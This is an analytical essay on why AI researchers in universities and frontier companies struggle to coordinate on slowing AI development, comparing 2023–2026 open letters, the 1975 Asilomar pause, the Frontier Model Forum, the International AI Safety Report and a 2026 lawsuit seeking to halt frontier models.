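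As thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the July 2026 letter from company employees, "Pacing the Frontier", asked for the means to slow AI development but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In November, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while racing to build self-improving AI.

| Statement | Academic signatories | Signatories from leading companies |
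|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk, 2023 | Many, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Ban on superintelligence, 2025 | Many, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell | A few employees, but almost no leaders |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | None, because it was for company employees | More than 1,200 employees, including senior executives |
| MisAnthropic Statement, 2026 | About half of the first 90 or so names | No current staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta among the first names |

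The 2023 statement drew support from both sides of the divide. Of 50 prominent signatories, about 20 worked at universities or research institutes and about 20 at companies that build AI. Some signatories have worked on both sides. Hinton signed as a professor only weeks after leaving Google. Anca Dragan and Dawn Song signed as Berkeley professors, but *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the July 2026 list, identifies them as vice-presidents at Google and Meta. They signed both statements, so moving to a company evidently did not stop them from supporting a public warning.

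The call for a ban was much harder for company staff to sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) reports that by November 2025 six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. The institute found no current Meta staff among the signatories, although its newsletter had mentioned researchers from Meta. The chief executive of z.AI, a Chinese developer, did sign. The small number of signatures is weak evidence of what employees believe, since anyone who signs is asking the government to prohibit something their employer is trying to build.

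Company staff were much more willing to support a limit that would apply to everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that signatories of Pacing the Frontier included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Of the 1,134 signatories in akrolsmir's copy, 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. Google and Meta have far more employees than the other two, so a much smaller share of their staff signed. Almost a quarter of the signatories were anonymous, even though executives at their companies had signed openly.

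Both academics and people in industry signed the November statement against Anthropic. Many of the professors who signed it first work in mathematics, philosophy or law, not AI. Signatories from industry included Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) also drew attention to the signature of Guillaume Verdon, who is known for arguing that AI should develop faster. Campaigners for a pause signed too, though they and Verdon agree about very little besides their opposition to Anthropic.

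Four of the 50 prominent signatories from 2023 signed this statement at its launch: Babuschkin, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. They had joined Amodei in the earlier warning but now thought his company was part of the danger. Hinton, Bengio and Russell were not among the initial signatories.

A researcher's employer therefore matters most when a statement calls for stopping the leading companies or blames them. Even then, the divide is between those companies' current staff and a mixed group of outsiders, some of whom have their own AI companies.

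Researchers from both sides can still work together on difficult subjects. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) has Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark among its co-authors. It also lists Song, under a Berkeley affiliation, two months after she signed the July letter as a Meta vice-president. Writing a paper together takes more trust than signing a one-sentence statement, but it does not require a company to share confidential data with the other co-authors.

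### How biologists paused in 1974

Scientists have managed a common response to a risk before. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, later recalled fears that it would create new plagues or irreversibly damage the environment (*Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, 2004). He met a small group of colleagues at MIT in April 1974, and in July they published a letter asking scientists to stop such experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium.

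The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) describes about 150 participants, mostly American scientists, with some people from companies and government agencies and 16 journalists. They agreed to resume the research under strict guidelines, which required more secure laboratories for more dangerous experiments and, for some experiments, weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had helped write the 1974 letter but now opposed any regulation. The others overruled him, according to *Asilomar '75* (2008), a blog post about an essay Berg had just published in *Nature*.

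The researchers who agreed to the pause gave up fairly little. It lasted about seven months, and a biologist who waited might lose the credit for a discovery but had no customers or investors to disappoint. An academic would have gained little by breaking the moratorium secretly, because academics earn credit by publishing. Most of the researchers also depended on public grants. When the US National Institutes of Health turned the Asilomar recommendations into formal guidelines in 1976, it could withdraw money from universities that ignored them, but it could only ask private companies to comply.

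Universities already had commercial interests in gene cloning, though. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety and commercial hopes from the start. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium. The moratorium came just before large sums of money were at stake. Genentech, the first major company to use the method, started in 1976.

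Berg concluded from this in the 2008 essay that scientists at publicly funded institutions should work with the public on regulation as early as possible, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated the research. Corporate scientists came to dominate AI research years ago, and AI companies have much more to lose from a long pause than the biologists had.

Berg's warning is more convincing about money than about scientists' attitudes. More than a thousand company employees have now asked for a way to slow their own industry, which biologists at a drug company might never have done. But they have no funder like the National Institutes of Health, with power over all of them. To gain similar influence, a government would have to use something else AI companies need, such as chips, electricity or permission to sell their products.

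Asilomar also dealt with an easier problem. The organisers kept biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory accidents. An agreement on AI that left out deliberate misuse would not address the worry researchers mentioned most often in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey. Many of the fears about recombinant DNA proved unfounded, so governments could relax the rules within a few years, but nobody can promise AI companies that a pause would end so soon.

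### A forum, a report and a lawsuit

The companies cooperate on safety through their own body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members compare methods of testing for dangerous abilities and have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. They also helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research, some of it at universities.

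This cooperation can help with problems that every member wants to fix. If one company discovers a trick that makes chatbots explain how to build a weapon, it loses little by warning the others. But the forum cannot order a member to delay a model, and academics who receive its grants do not become members. Rivals that agreed among themselves to delay products might also break competition law, which is one reason to involve a government.

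The International AI Safety Report is much closer to the academic tradition. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit in Britain, Bengio chairs it, and some 30 countries nominate advisers. About 100 experts, most from outside the leading companies, summarise what is known about the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The report gives governments a shared account of the evidence, but its writers deliberately make no policy recommendations and depend heavily on what companies choose to publish.

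A court could stop a company from building a model, which neither body can do. On 12 November 2026 four American advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The groups asked a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models, Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The groups' evidence includes cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology could destroy humanity.

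An order against all five companies would remove each one's fear of losing to the other four. But it would not bind Chinese developers, and smaller American ones could try to catch up. A judge may also hesitate to halt most of an industry that Congress has chosen not to regulate. No university or AI company is among the plaintiffs, so if the case goes ahead, the judge will need experts who understand frontier models and do not work for the defendants.

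### Why coordination is weak

People inside the companies mostly blame competition. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no laboratory can accept the disadvantage of slowing down alone. Suppose two companies can each pause or race. If both pause, each gets a result worth 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer 3. To escape this prisoner's dilemma, the companies need a rule that punishes whoever races.

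Now suppose the companies fear an accident so much that racing alone is worth only 2. Each would then rather pause if it is sure the other will too. They might still both race out of mistrust, but a reliable way to check on each other could be enough to stop them.

Statements from insiders support both versions. Pachocki wrote that "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A leader in the second situation would think this. Fortune (2026) reported that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he said that it and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. That sounds more like the first situation.

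But companies have not always welcomed rules that apply to everyone. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required all large developers to take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic cautiously supported an amended version. The governor vetoed the bill. A company willing to slow down if its competitors did too had some reason to support it, although a state law would have done little about foreign competition. Academics were also divided. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, but Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, argued that it would harm university research by discouraging companies from releasing open models.

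Competition between countries helps explain why governments have not stepped in. Swenson reported that President Trump wants to keep the United States ahead of China and has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, though he is open to more guardrails. Competition with China is a reason not to slow American companies down, but it is a much weaker reason not to require confidential audits or regulators' access to models, which would take little time. Congress had not required either measure, so competition with China can't be the whole explanation.

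The remaining possibility is that researchers honestly disagree. Those who want faster progress have no reason to support a pause, and in Grace and colleagues' survey they slightly outnumbered those who wanted slower progress. But people who disagree about the present danger can still agree on what to do if it becomes clear. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for companies to stop together when tests reveal a dangerous ability, cites a survey of 51 experts. Of these, 98% thought the leading laboratories should test for dangerous abilities, and 93% thought they should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous ones. The survey was small, and most of the disagreement is probably about what "sufficiently dangerous" means, which the experts did not have to say.

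People who already want their industry to slow down keep going, and competition between companies explains this better than disagreement about risk does. That competition would continue even if every academic joined a company and the split disappeared. The split's larger effect is probably to make the disagreement harder to resolve. Academics who doubt a company's warning usually can't examine the evidence for it, and company researchers who have seen the evidence have a financial interest in how governments respond. A government deciding whether to halt a particular model would have to rely on one group or the other unless it had its own experts with access to the model.
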